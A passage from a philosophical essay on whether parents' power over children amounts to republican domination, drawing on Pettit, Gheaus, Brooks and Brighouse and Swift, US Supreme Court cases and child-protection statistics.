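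Locke's chapter contains an example of temporary power that failed to end. He supposes that in the early ages of the world, families lived far apart and grown children went on obeying their father out of habit. Nobody took much notice of when they came of age, so fathers gradually became kings. Locke tells the story to show that these kings ruled by their children's tacit consent, but to a republican it looks more like a warning that a father's power can outlast childhood. Locke also notes that a father can keep his adult children obedient through what he might leave them in his will.

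Parents usually also decide when a child is ready for independence. If Maya's mother doesn't want to let go, she can judge that Maya isn't mature enough, and she can make that true by never letting Maya practise. Outsiders seldom correct this. According to Hadsell's *Why (and How) States Protect Children* (2026), states intervene only when parents violate a small subset of their children's rights. If a mother stifles her daughter without abusing or neglecting her, probably nobody will intervene.

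The argument from development limits which powers parents can justify. It rules out the Roman father's lifelong authority, as well as a legal right to stop a ten-year-old's harmless visits or to choose a sixteen-year-old's religion. But it doesn't guarantee that parents will use their remaining powers well or give them up on time, so it can't show that their child is free from domination. Maya's parents may sincerely intend to let her decide about the Saturday visits once she is ten, but that intention won't protect her if they change their minds.

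## Is parental power still domination when it serves the child's interests?

That intention would matter more if something held Maya's parents to it. Some republicans think such a constraint distinguishes parents from masters. Parents have a great deal of power over a child, but on this view the power isn't arbitrary, and so isn't domination, if it has to serve the child's interests. The argument depends almost entirely on parents being required to serve those interests, not just intending to.

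### By luck, by character or by compulsion

Three fathers get their daughters vaccinated against measles. Tom does it to impress a nurse at the clinic. Sam has read about measles and would do almost anything to keep his daughter well. Luis lives in a country where the law requires the vaccine unless a doctor certifies that it would endanger the child, and the school nurse will give it whether or not he agrees.

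All three girls end up protected against measles, but only Luis's daughter doesn't depend on her father for it. Tom's daughter was lucky, and Sam's has a loving father who could still change his mind after watching misleading videos. The slaves of a kind master are in the same position as Sam's daughter. So republicans who defend parental power by appealing to the child's interests must mean that something besides the parents' own goodwill compels them to serve those interests.

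The philosopher Christopher McMahon had written that republicans accept government interference if it tracks citizens' interests. In *The Determinacy of Republican Policy*, Pettit (2006) replied that it must be "forced to track" them, because it could otherwise do so by accident. Republican writers sometimes blur this difference. Gheaus quotes a formula, which she attributes to Pettit, on which you dominate someone if you wield power over them in a way that fails to track their well-being. Taken literally, this would mean that a kind master does not dominate anyone. Her own definition avoids the problem because it concerns the ability to set back a person's interests with impunity.

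Compulsion comes in degrees. Pettit measures a power of arbitrary interference by how hard it would be to use and how much its holder would lose by using it, so a fixed fine for refusing a vaccine leaves a rich father with more power than a poor one. In Pettit's recent work, social norms and the prospect of ostracism can be enough to restrain powerful people, even without pressure from the law. This probably helps children less than adults, because neighbours can't shun a father for something they never see.

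### Why rules and control don't fit small children

Power might also stop being arbitrary when known rules constrain it, or when the people subject to it control it. *What is arbitrary power?* (Arnold and Harris, 2017) compares these two readings with the one based on interests and raises objections to them. None of the three was designed with children in mind, but the philosopher Colin Macleod has examined how they apply to children.

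Macleod, who came to the subject through education, argues that schooling helps secure the conditions for living without domination and that republicans have paid it little attention. Gheaus reports him as arguing that neither rules nor control gives a workable account of what it is to dominate a child. Lovett requires that everyone concerned know the rules. Children are surely among those concerned, but a toddler doesn't understand even good family law. Pettit's later reading requires that people control the power over them, and small children have neither the ability nor the moral authority to do so.

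On both readings, every toddler is dominated no matter what anyone does, so neither reading is much help in deciding which reforms to make.

Defenders of the two readings could reply that other adults might stand in for the child. Perhaps it is enough if teachers, doctors and judges know the rules, or if they control the parents on the child's behalf. But these adults would need to know what to insist on, and they cannot ask a baby what he wants, as they could ask an adult client. They would have to go by what is good for him, so both readings would again rely on the child's interests.

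Rules also need the right content. Suppose a well-known and strictly enforced law required fathers to beat their sons once for every lie. A father under this law has no discretion, so by Lovett's test his power to beat his son may not be arbitrary. Lovett could call the law unjust for other reasons, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody dominates the boy.

These arguments make a good case for judging power over small children by whether it serves their interests. Macleod himself suggests that intervening in children's lives is legitimate if it does.

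### Why the same standard would dominate an adult

Pettit wrote that interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to track people's interests "according to their own judgments". In his exchange with McMahon, he meant their "avowable" interests, the ones they are disposed to avow, whether or not they ought to, rather than whatever is objectively good for them. His model is the crew of Ulysses, who keep him tied to the mast because he told them to.

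Suppose the law compelled doctors to do whatever was medically best for you, over your protests. If you are a competent adult, their power would be arbitrary on Pettit's account, however reliably it served your health, because your own view of your interests would have no effect on what they did.

In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit changed the test for domination to whether the person affected by a power controls it. On that view, paternalism towards a competent adult is clearly domination, however much good it does. The change is smaller than it seems, because the earlier test already relied on the adult's own judgement.

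A young child's own judgement can't play this role. Gheaus points out that children avow some interests that adults rightly frustrate, such as a fifth ice cream after dinner, and fail to avow other interests they have, such as going to school. She therefore follows Victoria Costa in measuring power over young children by what is objectively good for them. Unlike Costa, she lets the measure change as the child grows. Once a child can competently judge what is good for her in some area of life, power over her in that area has to track the interests she avows.

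This allows Gheaus to apply one principle to children and adults. Power over someone who hasn't consented to it must be justified by that person's interests. If the person can speak for herself, or could before she fell ill, her own view of those interests counts. If she never could, others have to work out what is good for her. But what counts as domination now varies with age. An official who managed a thirty-year-old woman strictly for her own good would dominate her, but would not dominate a three-year-old by doing the same.

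The defence of parents doesn't simply extend to masters. If inspectors compelled a plantation owner to keep his slaves healthy, well fed and cheerful, his power would track their well-being. But the slaves would be capable of running their own lives, and he would be stopping them.

Other republicans give more weight to what the young say. Dumitru (2018), in *Freedom as non-domination, education and the common avowable interests of pupils*, criticises Romanian education law from a republican standpoint and proposes reforms so that schooling tracks the interests that pupils share and are ready to avow. This standard suits fifteen-year-olds much better than five-year-olds. For most of childhood, both standards apply, but to different decisions.

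### What is in a child's interest?

Gheaus divides children's interests into two kinds. Well-being interests cover a good childhood and what it requires, including safety, food, shelter, healthcare, education and close relationships with people the child can trust. Respect interests come from the child's status as someone who can become autonomous. The child needs the means to become autonomous, and meanwhile she should be free to decide whatever she is already able to decide.

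The list includes a child's interest in choosing for herself as well as her well-being. Parents who never let a clever, contented fifteen-year-old daughter make a decision might pass the test if only well-being counted. They fail because she has an interest in making her own choices even when they would choose better. The owner of the supervised plantation fails for the same reason.

It is also a mistake to judge parental power by comparing a child's life with what it would be if nobody looked after her, since even very bad parents usually do better than none. By that comparison, a Roman father who kept his son alive and fed was serving the boy's interests, but he didn't need the power to kill him to do that. Gheaus holds that adults' power over children must be fully justifiable by the children's own interests, so it matters whether a particular power could be removed without loss to the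 child.

This is less demanding than it sounds, because Gheaus separates what parents must provide from what they may prevent. In her view, children have a right to adequate care, not the best possible care, and the ban on domination doesn't by itself oblige anybody to promote their well-being. But parents have no right to stop other people, or the child herself, from benefiting her. If Maya's parents can't afford piano lessons, they do her no wrong. But if a neighbour offers to teach her for free and they refuse because they dislike the neighbour, they are using a power that her interests don't justify.

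### Two faults in the law

Gheaus argues that present family law fails this standard in two ways. It gives people the role of parent without any check on whether they are the best available for the child, and it gives them powers that they may use against the child's interests to serve their own.

The first fault is that a baby's biological parents normally become his custodians at birth without any test, and nobody else can claim the role merely because they would do it better. Gheaus accepts that this might often be best for babies, but notes that defenders of the practice usually appeal to the parents' claims instead. She cites decisions to give custody to genetic fathers who came forward years after other people had successfully adopted the child. Someone had wrongfully shut these fathers out before the birth, and the philosopher Norvin Richards, who reports the decisions, defends them.

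Vaccination illustrates the second fault. Gheaus observed in 2020 that many legislatures let parents refuse a vaccine that poses no special risk to their child. The child bears the danger of the disease, while the parents remain free to act on their own opinions. Liberals object to this too, and some argue for compulsory vaccination. But liberals, as Gheaus describes them, object to how parents use their power, and republicans should also object to parents having it. By that standard, Maya's parents had a power they should not have had, because they could have refused to vaccinate her, even though they did not.

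Circumcision is a more complicated example. Gheaus objects to parents' power to circumcise a son to preserve their culture, because it lets them express their own values through his body. Ear piercing is her milder example. Parents who circumcise a son may answer that they are doing it for him, since belonging to a community is one of his interests, and perhaps one of the greatest.

That answer has some merit, but it isn't enough to make the parents' case. The boy might be able to belong without the operation, or to have it later at his own request. And even if it is good for him, the law in most places doesn't require his parents to act for his good, so they may choose it because they like how it looks.

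### Do adults have a claim to be parents?

In *Family Values* (2014), the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift argue that adults' interests, as well as children's, should count in deciding who may be a parent. They call this a dual-interest account. They hold that raising a child is a central part of a flourishing life for many people, and that nothing else can replace it. They therefore deny that children have a right to the best available parent, since such a right could prevent competent people from becoming parents.

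Brighouse and Swift disagree with Gheaus less than it first appears. In *Advantage, Authority, Autonomy and Continuity* (2015), they separate the question of who may be a parent from that of what parents may do. Adults' interests matter only to the first question. The rights that come with the role are entirely fiduciary, like a trustee's, and parents have them only so that they can do the job properly. Brighouse and Swift add that anyone who wanted a child in order to have somebody to control would be badly missing the point. Their view gives the law no more reason than Gheaus's does to let parents refuse a vaccine for the parents' own sake.

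Gheaus had compared children to refugees who need someone to settle them into a new country, and suggested that we should choose their hosts entirely for the refugees' sake. Brighouse and Swift reply by supposing that refugees will keep arriving, and that most of those who settle will later want very much to be hosts themselves. A refugee who considered her whole life might prefer a system that let her be a host if she was good enough. Children are in a similar position, because most of them will grow up to want children. For those who won't, Brighouse and Swift imagine a parent admitting to a child that somebody else would have raised her better, and hoping that she has no complaint because the parent was good enough.

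In *Sufficientarian Parenting Must be Child-Centered* (2017), Gheaus answers that this exchange is good only if nothing can replace parenthood. People also flourish by travelling the world or devoting themselves to a cause, and nobody has time for every good life. Besides, we don't normally give one person authority over another for the first person's benefit, even if that person has no other way to get the life they deserve. If children matter as much as adults, she sees no reason to make an exception for them.

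She is right that parenthood would be an unusual case, but making the exception doesn't obviously give parents arbitrary power. A judge may get her post partly because she has always wanted it, and a better lawyer may have missed out. That doesn't give her arbitrary power over defendants, provided that the law and the higher courts constrain what she does. Similarly, if something compelled parents to serve their children's interests, a good-enough mother who got the role partly for her own sake would be under the same constraint as anyone else.

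Gheaus has two ways of resisting this comparison between parents and judges. First, she says that a state which hands out power over children for the sake of adults dominates those children, so the complaint may be against the state even when the parents behave well. Second, parents have far more discretion than judges, so it matters more who they are.

### The best available parent

The philosopher Peter Vallentyne takes a stricter view than Brighouse and Swift. He argues that the right to raise a child belongs to the best available parent, meaning the willing person whose having the right would be best for the child. This seems to allow a richer and wiser couple to take Maya away.

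Vallentyne's rule doesn't have that result, because it makes custody secure once an adequate parent has it. According to Gheaus, his reasoning is that loving people would hesitate to become parents if a better candidate could displace them at any time, and that the people who weren't put off might be the ones who attach least easily. Children in general would then be worse off, even if a few gained from a change of parents. She adds that children nearly always lose a great deal when they lose the people they are attached to. Both reasons are based only on children's interests.

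Security makes the rule much less alarming for Maya, but is harder to apply to her newborn brother, who hasn't had six years to become attached to anyone. Gheaus thinks that babies may already have a valuable relationship with the parent who carried them, and that breaking it could do them serious harm. If so, his birth mother will often be the best available parent. When she isn't, the rule still favours a stranger over a decent mother, and many people will think this counts against it.

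Vallentyne lets adults' interests count in only one case. If two candidates would be equally good for the child, the right to raise him may go to the one who would gain more from it. Gheaus rejects even this, arguing that parents always dominate their children to some degree in practice, and that nobody's wish to hold such power should count in their favour. This objection seems too severe. Somebody has to raise the child, and if both candidates would be equally good for him, choosing the one who would gain more does him no harm.

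### A licence to have children

The law could keep children away from unsuitable parents by testing people in advance. The American philosopher Hugh LaFollette proposed in 1980 that states should license parents, and returned to the idea in 2010. States already require a licence for activities that need skill and can badly hurt other people, such as driving and practising medicine. Raising children also needs skill and can badly hurt them, and adoption agencies already investigate applicants. LaFollette wanted to screen out only people likely to abuse or neglect a child, not to find the best parents.

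Gheaus thinks that republican principles strongly support some such scheme, and more demanding ones than LaFollette's, but she has several doubts about putting it into practice:

- Experts keep changing their minds about good parenting, so they are unlikely to agree on a test for it, let alone a reliable one.
- Taking children from parents who fail could destroy relationships that matter to them.
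- Officials can't watch closely what happens in private homes without damaging family life.
- It is hard to see how a state could make people comply, since they can have children without asking anybody.

She leaves open whether these doubts are decisive. They are much stronger objections to a search for the best parents than to LaFollette's modest test, since people who disagree about bedtimes can agree that a man convicted of hurting children shouldn't have sole charge of a baby. Enforcement is difficult either way, because somebody has to decide what happens to a baby whose parents have no licence.

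A licence also gives the wrong kind of protection. At best, it shows that applicants are disposed to treat a child well. Sam would pass easily, but his daughter would still depend on his not changing his mind. Driving licences make roads safer partly because speed limits and police also constrain licensed drivers. Licensing parents might reduce the number of children they harm, which is an excellent reason to consider it, but it wouldn't compel a licensed parent to do anything.

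### Who decides what is good for a child?

Any standard based on a child's interests needs a way to identify them, but people often disagree about what they are, and experts can too. In 2010 the Dutch medical association argued that circumcising boys without a medical need violated their rights and had no convincing health benefits. Two years later the American Academy of Pediatrics concluded that the benefits of circumcising newborn boys outweighed the risks, though not by enough to recommend it for everyone.

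One answer is Pettit's requirement that parents follow ordinary ideas of what is good for children, which rules out a father raising his son on raw liver because of his own theory. Wu objects that this leaves the standard to social consensus, and history gives the objection some support. For a long time, many teachers and parents forced left-handed children to write with their right hands. They were following the ordinary ideas of the day, but it would be strange to conclude that they were therefore serving the children's interests.

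McMahon raised a more general version of this problem against Pettit in 2005. When reasonable people disagree about what citizens' interests require, a republican state settles the matter by a fair procedure. But if the procedure's outcome defines which interference is arbitrary, the state can't get the answer wrong, and nobody can use the ideal of non-domination to criticise its decision.

Pettit replied that McMahon had things backwards. Whether something forces an interferer to track a person's avowable interests is a question of fact, and a good procedure approves interference because it is already non-arbitrary, rather than making it non-arbitrary by approving it. This reply works fairly well for adults, because there is a fact about what they are ready to avow, but much less well for Maya's brother, who isn't ready to avow anything. Somebody has to judge what is good for a small child,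 so McMahon's problem returns.

Pettit's reply still offers a distinction that can be applied to children, between what is wrong and what the state may do about it. He considers a society where nearly everyone shares a religious belief that puts wives under their husbands' power, and where people aren't disposed to avow an interest in changing this. He holds that the state has no authority to intervene there, but that republicans still have grounds for complaint. Similarly, a vote, a court or a panel of doctors may have to settle what the law will treat as good for a child, but their decision doesn't make it good, and a later vote or court can find that it was mistaken.

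Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that if the people are strong enough to resist their government, they are also strong enough to dominate any individual. So if a child's interests were whatever most people believed them to be, she would be in the power of public opinion instead of her parents.

People also disagree less about children's interests than the hard cases suggest. In *Family Values Reconsidered* (2017), Brighouse and Swift rely on just five: physical, cognitive, emotional and moral development, and the quality of childhood itself. They argue that even people who think the state should stay neutral about the good life can accept most of these, since future citizens need healthy bodies and the ability to think, whatever they come to believe. A devout family and an atheist one could both accept most of the list, though they would soon disagree about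 what moral development involves.

Maya's vaccine falls on the side where agreement is possible. She is six, hates needles and would certainly avow an interest in avoiding one, but she can't yet weigh a sore arm against measles. Her parents hesitated because they were worried about side effects, a factual question on which doctors have far better evidence than parents do. If Maya had an allergy that made the vaccine dangerous, refusing it would serve her interests, and a law with medical exemptions would allow that. A law that lets parents refuse for any reason gives them more power than her interests require. The state may also want her vaccinated to protect other children, but that is a separate argument. Her parents therefore currently have arbitrary power over the vaccine, which a fairly ordinary change in the law would remove.

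Experts cannot, however, settle whether Maya's religious upbringing is good for her. Her parents sincerely believe that raising her in their faith is the best thing they can do for her, while the neighbours think it is a waste of time. If the state went by majority opinion, what counted as good for Maya could change whenever the majority's views did.

Gheaus says that using a child as a means of practising one's own religion is an obvious form of domination. But she accepts that when adults share their values with a child, they are often trying to make the child's life better, and that children learn what it is to hold a value from adults who hold it wholeheartedly. Brighouse and Swift want parents to have less power to shape children's values than they do now, but enough that they don't have to raise a child in ways they think deeply misguided.

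The law can still protect Maya from some things parents do in the name of religion. Her parents can't claim to be serving her interests if they withhold medicine she needs, keep her from learning to read, or make sure she could never manage outside the faith. Within those limits they may choose any religion or none. They don't have to choose the one that would be best for her, and nobody is in a position to say publicly which one that is. Even a well-designed law that tracked her interests wherever it could would leave her parents with some arbitrary power over her religious upbringing.

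## Can law and state oversight turn parental power into legitimate authority?

A judge who sometimes passes the wrong sentence need not dominate defendants, because the law and the higher courts constrain her. Perhaps the same is true of parents. Maya's parents could then choose her religion without dominating her, even though nobody can show that they chose the best one, as long as other people set and enforced limits on the choice.

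### Good laws or good parents?

In 1996 Pettit suggested roughly this remedy: "a culture of children's rights and appropriate guards against child abuse", as quoted by Gheaus. He didn't say what this would involve, but the same paper describes three ways to reduce one person's power over another. A state can protect weaker people, regulate how stronger people use their resources, or give weaker people resources of their own. For children, that might mean a ban on beating them, rules about home-schooling, and a lawyer who acts for the child.

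The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the General Assembly adopted in 1989, is the nearest thing to a worldwide culture of children's rights. Canopy Forum's *Why Suffer the Children* (2020) describes its fifty-four articles as covering a child's rights to life, a name, parental care, education, health care, play, and freedom of thought and expression. Every member of the United Nations except the United States has ratified it. First Things' *Abandoning Children to Their Rights*, which criticizes the convention, quotes a UN catalogue according to which governments accept responsibility for "protecting the child from the power of parents". The critic finds this alarming, but a republican would think it a fair description of what the state should do.

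John Ferejohn doubted that law could make parental power legitimate inside private homes. Gheaus reports that he concluded we have to rely on parents' virtue instead. He is right about the limits of supervision, but relying on virtue repeats the argument that a master's power is acceptable if he is kind.

Pettit does give virtue some weight. In the 1996 paper, he argues that a power-holder who is something of a saint dominates less intensely if she accepts that others may challenge and rebuke her by the standards she professes, because she then can't interfere with complete impunity. Her kindness alone changes nothing. A mother who would be ashamed if her sister called her unfair has a little less power than one who wouldn't care, though this doesn't help much if no one knows what she does at home.

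Hadsell argues that parents' virtue could never be enough to make their power legitimate. Following Kant, he holds that people who bring a child into the world owe her an upbringing that will make her independent, and that parents have authority only to do what this requires. Without a state, the child would have rights against her parents, but nobody would have the authority to enforce most of them. She would depend on her parents' will even if they were perfectly virtuous, and Hadsell compares such parents to enslavers who use their power benevolently. A state that can make, apply and enforce family law removes this defect. He concludes that there is probably no good objection in principle to licensing or monitoring parents, though there may be practical ones.

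Many defenders of parental rights think parents' authority doesn't come from the state, because parents had it before any state existed. Humanum Review's *The Pre-Political Origins of Parental Rights* defends this view against scholars who want the state to overrule fit parents more often, and Torres (2026), in *Toward an Office of Parental Rights in Texas*, treats parental rights as natural rights. But if parents' rights are older than the state, children's rights presumably are too, and somebody has to enforce those as well.

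Oversight also requires some virtue in the people who carry it out. A law against neglect protects children only if teachers report what they see and social workers act on it. Simpson argues that republicans traditionally thought civic virtue necessary, but that Pettit can't consistently rely on it. This difficulty is real but smaller than the one facing Ferejohn, because a doctor may notice a bruise that a careless teacher misses, while a child whose parents lack virtue has no other parents at home to make up for it.

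### Brooks on what citizens can authorise

Brooks has worked out the legal answer in most detail, using Pettit's idea of discursive control. People have it when they can reason with others about decisions, have access to the discussions where this happens, and count there as equals rather than as second-class citizens. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Interference dominates a person only if it is arbitrary.
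2. Interference is not arbitrary if it stays within limits over which the citizens have discursive control.
3. In a republic, citizens have this control over the limits on what parents may do to children.
4. So parents who stay within the limits do not dominate their children.

Parents may choose how to feed a child, but they may not starve her. Brooks thinks the limits on parental power should direct parents towards making the child independent and give them less discretion as she grows.

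Within the legal limits, parents are free to make different choices. Brooks compares them to police officers, who decide whether to search or arrest someone, and to judges, who choose between prison and a community sentence. Two officers may treat similar suspects differently. Citizens who dislike this can tighten the rules, but until they do, neither officer dominates anyone by using the discretion the rules allow. Brooks thinks it would be absurd for republicans to reject all such discretion, and Pettit agrees that even the best laws leave a good deal of discretion.

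Children take no part in setting the limits on parental power. Brooks replies that most adults don't either. Hardly anyone now alive helped decide that theft should be a crime, yet the law against theft dominates nobody, because citizens in general control it and those who want to can join the discussion.

A toddler couldn't join the discussion even if she wanted to, but Brooks answers that adults are in the same position whenever a debate requires expertise they lack. An adult who can't follow an argument about reactor safety is not dominated by the resulting rules, as long as other citizens can. The toddler's incapacity is also temporary.

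Brooks takes more seriously the complaint that the rules shut out children as a class. He replies partly that citizens still set the limits by reasoning together, rather than each parent setting them alone. He adds that no one belongs to this class permanently. Children grow up, and they will then be able to change the rules they were raised under before those rules apply to their own children.

The reply about theft is sound, but the one about expertise is weaker. In a passage Brooks quotes, Pettit says nobody can belong to every group that discusses public questions, and that belonging to any one of them is enough to be recognized by all. An adult who can't follow a debate about reactors can still argue about schools or taxes, but a three-year-old doesn't belong to any such group.

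Brooks also draws on restorative justice, in which an offender who admits guilt can meet the victim and agree on how to make amends. Pettit favours it because the offender faces interference without domination. But the offender attends the meeting, speaks for himself, and may refuse the agreement and go to court. A child has none of these protections when other people decide what her parents may do to her.

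### Is a parent like a police officer?

If an officer searches you without good reason, you can complain, sue, or ask a court to exclude the evidence. In the 1996 paper, Pettit argues that judges and police officers can have some discretion without dominating anyone only if the possibility of appeal and sanctions stops them from using it to harm a person deliberately with impunity. Brooks says much more about who sets the limits on parents than about appeals against what parents do within them.

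Suppose a father sends his son to a strict boarding school out of spite, because the boy took his mother's side in an argument. Boarding schools are legal and this one is well run, so the father has stayed within the law. A judge who lengthened a sentence for a similar reason would be abusing her office. A higher court could overturn the sentence if the reason came out, but the boy has nobody he can ask to review his father's decision.

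Republicans can avoid the silly conclusion that children should be able to appeal against bedtimes, since Pettit says in his recent work that people may not need protection from interference that imposes only trivial penalties. But losing a school, a religion or a much-loved nanny is not trivial, and children most need an appeal against decisions like these.

Parents also have much broader powers than police officers. Dailey, an American law professor, notes in *In Loco Reipublicae* that parents in the United States may forbid a child to speak, isolate her at home, keep books and the internet from her, and punish her physically. A police officer would need a court's permission to treat a suspect this way, and the court would refuse most of these measures.

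Dailey's own proposal would make the comparison with officials more accurate. On her account, parents stand in for the state and have constitutional duties to ensure that children acquire the knowledge and skills they need as citizens. Parents would then have something like an official's duties as well as an official's discretion. Brooks's argument seems to need a step like this. If citizens authorise parents as they authorise the police, they can also demand that parents explain themselves.

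Brooks also says that a parent's discretion to raise a child as a vegetarian is no more arbitrary than an adult's discretion to practise a religion. This comparison works less well, because the parent is deciding about somebody else's life, and republicans do not object to people having power over their own.

### Harsh limits, and children who have already grown up

Citizens can also reason together and reach a bad result. Sweden banned all physical punishment of children in 1979, while every American state still lets parents smack them within reason. On Brooks's argument, a Swedish father who smacks his daughter exceeds his authority, but a father in Ohio who does the same may be acting within his. A girl's freedom from domination would then depend on what most adults nearby think of smacking, which is odd.

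Brooks could answer that any limits citizens set must serve the child's interests. He does say that parents must support those interests. But then the child's interests, not public approval, justify the parents' power.

Pettit's paper better explains what is wrong with bad limits. He imagines a judge or police officer who enforces discriminatory laws but has no arbitrary power. This official might not dominate the people who suffer under the laws, but the legislature does, since it presumably could not have passed them if those people had been as well protected as everyone else. If adults let parents do to children what no adult may do to another, and the children's interests don't require it, the children have a similar complaint against the state.

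Democracies can also strengthen parents' legal position. In November 2025, after a public campaign, adults in Texas voted to amend the state constitution to affirm a parent's "fundamental right to exercise care, custody, and control" of a child, as quoted by The Cannon Online. The amendment gives children no new way to object to how their parents treat them.

The promise that children will one day control the rules doesn't help those who suffer under the rules now. During the Vietnam War, the United States drafted men from the age of eighteen, while most states made them wait until twenty-one to vote. A conscript could expect to have a say over the draft eventually, if he survived. Few people thought that this answered his complaint about being drafted without a vote, and in 1971 the country lowered the voting age to eighteen.

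The harms children complain about can also be irreversible. A woman whose parents kept her out of school can vote at thirty for compulsory schooling, but she can't get back the schooling she missed as a child. Some children die before they can vote. Others grow up to approve of how their parents treated them, and so have no wish to change the rules.

Brooks has shown that a power that leaves room for choice need not be arbitrary, and that children needn't personally approve the rules that protect them. But he hasn't shown that public approval is enough to make a parent's power legitimate. Citizens would also have to set limits on that power that they could justify to children, and somebody would have to enforce those limits.

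### What American judges presume about parents

The United States is a good test because its courts have said unusually clearly how much they trust parents. In *Parham v. J.R.* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a Georgia law that let parents place a child in a state mental hospital. One of the boys had entered hospital at the age of six. A lower court had required a formal hearing before a child lost his liberty in this way, but the Supreme Court held that an independent inquiry by a staff doctor could be enough. Chief Justice Burger wrote that the law had long recognised that "natural bonds of affection lead parents to act in the best interests" of their children. He accepted that some parents don't, but thought this was no reason to stop presuming that parents in general do.

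In *Troxel v. Granville* (2000), two grandparents in Washington State wanted to see more of their granddaughters after their son, the girls' father, died. The mother offered one short visit a month. State law let anyone ask a judge for visits, and let the judge grant them if they would be best for the child. The Supreme Court ruled for the mother by six votes to three. In the leading opinion, Justice O'Connor reasoned that because fit parents are presumed to act in their children's best interests, a judge must give special weight to their decisions. In dissent, Justice Stevens objected that the children might have their own interest in maintaining such relationships.

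A parent is fit, in this sense, if they care for the child adequately, which is a low standard. For parents who meet that standard, American law comes close to adopting Ferejohn's answer, because judges presume that they are virtuous unless someone shows otherwise. If Maya lived in the United States and her parents ended the Saturday visits, her former nanny might well have no right to bring a case. Even if she could bring one, she would have to overcome the presumption.

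The U.S. Supreme Court went further on religion in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025). A Maryland school board had added storybooks with gay and transgender characters to its lessons and stopped letting parents withdraw their children from those lessons. The Court held, again by six votes to three, that the religious parents who had sued were entitled to an order letting their children miss the lessons while the case went on. Howe (2025) reports in *Court allows parents to opt their children out of school lessons* that Justice Thomas added that a ruling for the board would have given schools "a playbook for evading the First Amendment".

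In a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Dunman on Mahmoud v. Taylor's Unanswered Questions* (2026), the law professor Joe Dunman notes that the Court based this parental right on a few of its own earlier decisions, not on the text or history of the First Amendment. One was *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which Amish parents won the right to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice Douglas objected that nobody had asked most of the children what they wanted, and that one of them might have wanted to be a pianist or an astronaut.

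In *Mahmoud*, parents who disliked an elected board's rule took the board to court and won. For a republican, this is contestation working much as it should. But a child who wanted to stay for the lesson had no comparable way to challenge her parents.

The Christian Post's *Supreme Court blocks California schools from hiding students' gender identity* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the Court also ruled against a California policy that required teachers to keep students' gender identity from parents. Parents have an obvious interest in knowing about something so important. But the ruling also gives a student who is afraid of her parents' reaction less reason to confide in a teacher.

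### Whom the state investigates, and whom it misses

Courts see few families, and most of the oversight that American parents face comes from child protective services, the state and county agencies that investigate reports of abuse and neglect. Using national records from 2003 to 2014, Hyunil Kim and colleagues (2017) calculated that 37 per cent of all children would face an investigation by the age of eighteen if the rates of those years continued throughout their childhood. The figure was 53 per cent for black children, 32 per cent for Hispanic children and 28 per cent for white children.

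Frank Edwards and colleagues (2021) did a similar calculation for the twenty most populous American counties, using records from 2014 to 2018. In the median county, 41 per cent of children could expect an investigation. Among black children, the figure ranged from 43 to 72 per cent across the counties. Both teams projected their figures from a few years of records rather than following the same children from birth to eighteen.

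Most investigations end without a finding against anyone. In the 2023 federal fiscal year, agencies investigated or otherwise responded to reports about roughly 3.1 million children and identified about 546,000 as victims of abuse or neglect, or about 7 in every 1,000 American children. Hadsell, relying on an older article by LaFollette, puts substantiated cases at two million a year and suggests that the true number is three times greater. The two million figure is far too high for recent years.

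He is still right that agencies miss many maltreated children. The federal government's fourth National Incidence Study, which covered 2005 and 2006, asked more than ten thousand teachers, doctors, police officers and other professionals in 122 counties to record the maltreated children they came across, then checked those records against the agencies' files. Agencies had investigated only 32 per cent of the children who had suffered actual harm. The study is now old, and it could not count children whom no professional had noticed.

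Surveys of families find much more maltreatment than official records show. David Finkelhor and colleagues (2015) conducted telephone interviews about 4,000 children, speaking directly to those aged ten or over and to caregivers of the younger ones. About 15 per cent of the children had suffered some maltreatment by a caregiver in the past year, and 5 per cent had suffered physical abuse. The official rate is under 1 per cent, partly because the survey's definition included emotional abuse that no agency would act on. But the survey may also have missed some maltreatment, since some of the caregivers who answered for young children were presumably the ones mistreating them.

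These figures are a problem for the view that oversight can turn parental power into legitimate authority. The state investigates more than a third of children at some point, yet misses many whose parents harm them. It also looks only for abuse and neglect, so an investigator who visited the boy in the boarding school would close the case after finding him well fed.

### When the overseer dominates

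Dorothy Roberts, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the oversight is itself the problem. In *Shattered Bonds* (2001) and *Torn Apart* (2022), she argues that American child protection should be called family policing. The system falls mostly on poor families, and especially on black and Native American ones. About three-quarters of confirmed victims in recent federal counts suffered neglect, and Roberts argues that agencies often call it neglect when parents can't afford decent housing, food or childcare. Because an agency can take their children, frightened parents agree to searches, classes and drug tests they would otherwise refuse. She wants to abolish the system and spend the money helping families directly.

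Roberts doesn't write as a republican, but she describes what republicans call imperium, power held by the state, as distinct from dominium, power held by private persons. Republicans think a state that protects people from one another can end up dominating them itself. A mother who must please a caseworker is in much the same position as a worker who must please his boss. ProPublica found in 2022 that New York City's child welfare agency inspected the homes of about 56,000 families a year and obtained, on average, fewer than a hundred court orders to enter. The other families let the investigators in, and many probably didn't feel free to refuse.

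Scholars disagree about how far racial bias explains the figures. Brett Drake and colleagues (2011) compared racial gaps in child protection with gaps in infant deaths and other measures of harm that caseworkers can't influence. The gaps were similar, which suggests that black families' greater poverty and the risks it brings explain much of the difference. That would weaken the charge of bias, but poor parents could still be dominated, because they are the most exposed to the agency's power and the least able to pay for a lawyer to contest it. Liberal Currents' *"Parental Rights" and the Authoritarian Family* complains that people who defend family autonomy against schools have shown little interest in these families.

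Research on foster care gives further evidence that this power is arbitrary. Joseph Doyle (2007) studied children in Illinois whose cases were assigned to investigators more or less at random. Some investigators removed children much more often than others, so he could compare similar children whose removal depended on who handled the case. In these borderline cases, children who stayed at home generally did better, with fewer teenage births and higher earnings. Max Gross and Jason Baron (2022) used the same method in Michigan but found that removal roughly halved later reports of maltreatment and improved children's attendance and mathematics scores.

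The two studies disagree about whether removal helps borderline children, and policies differ between states and over time. But both studies relied on the fact that investigators differed considerably in how they treated similar families. Whether a child stayed at home depended partly on which investigator was next in line for a case. Brooks would say that officials may differ within authorised limits. But with so much at stake, a family needs a quick and effective way to challenge the decision.

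Abolishing the agency would free parents from its power but leave some children entirely in the power of violent parents. Republicans have better reason to subject the agency to the kind of control they want for the police. They could require a warrant to enter a home without real consent, give parents a lawyer from the first visit, and stop treating poverty as neglect. Paying a family's rent would also give the agency less reason to visit, without making anyone more likely to hit a child. None of these measures requires giving parents more power over children.

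### Can children complain for themselves?

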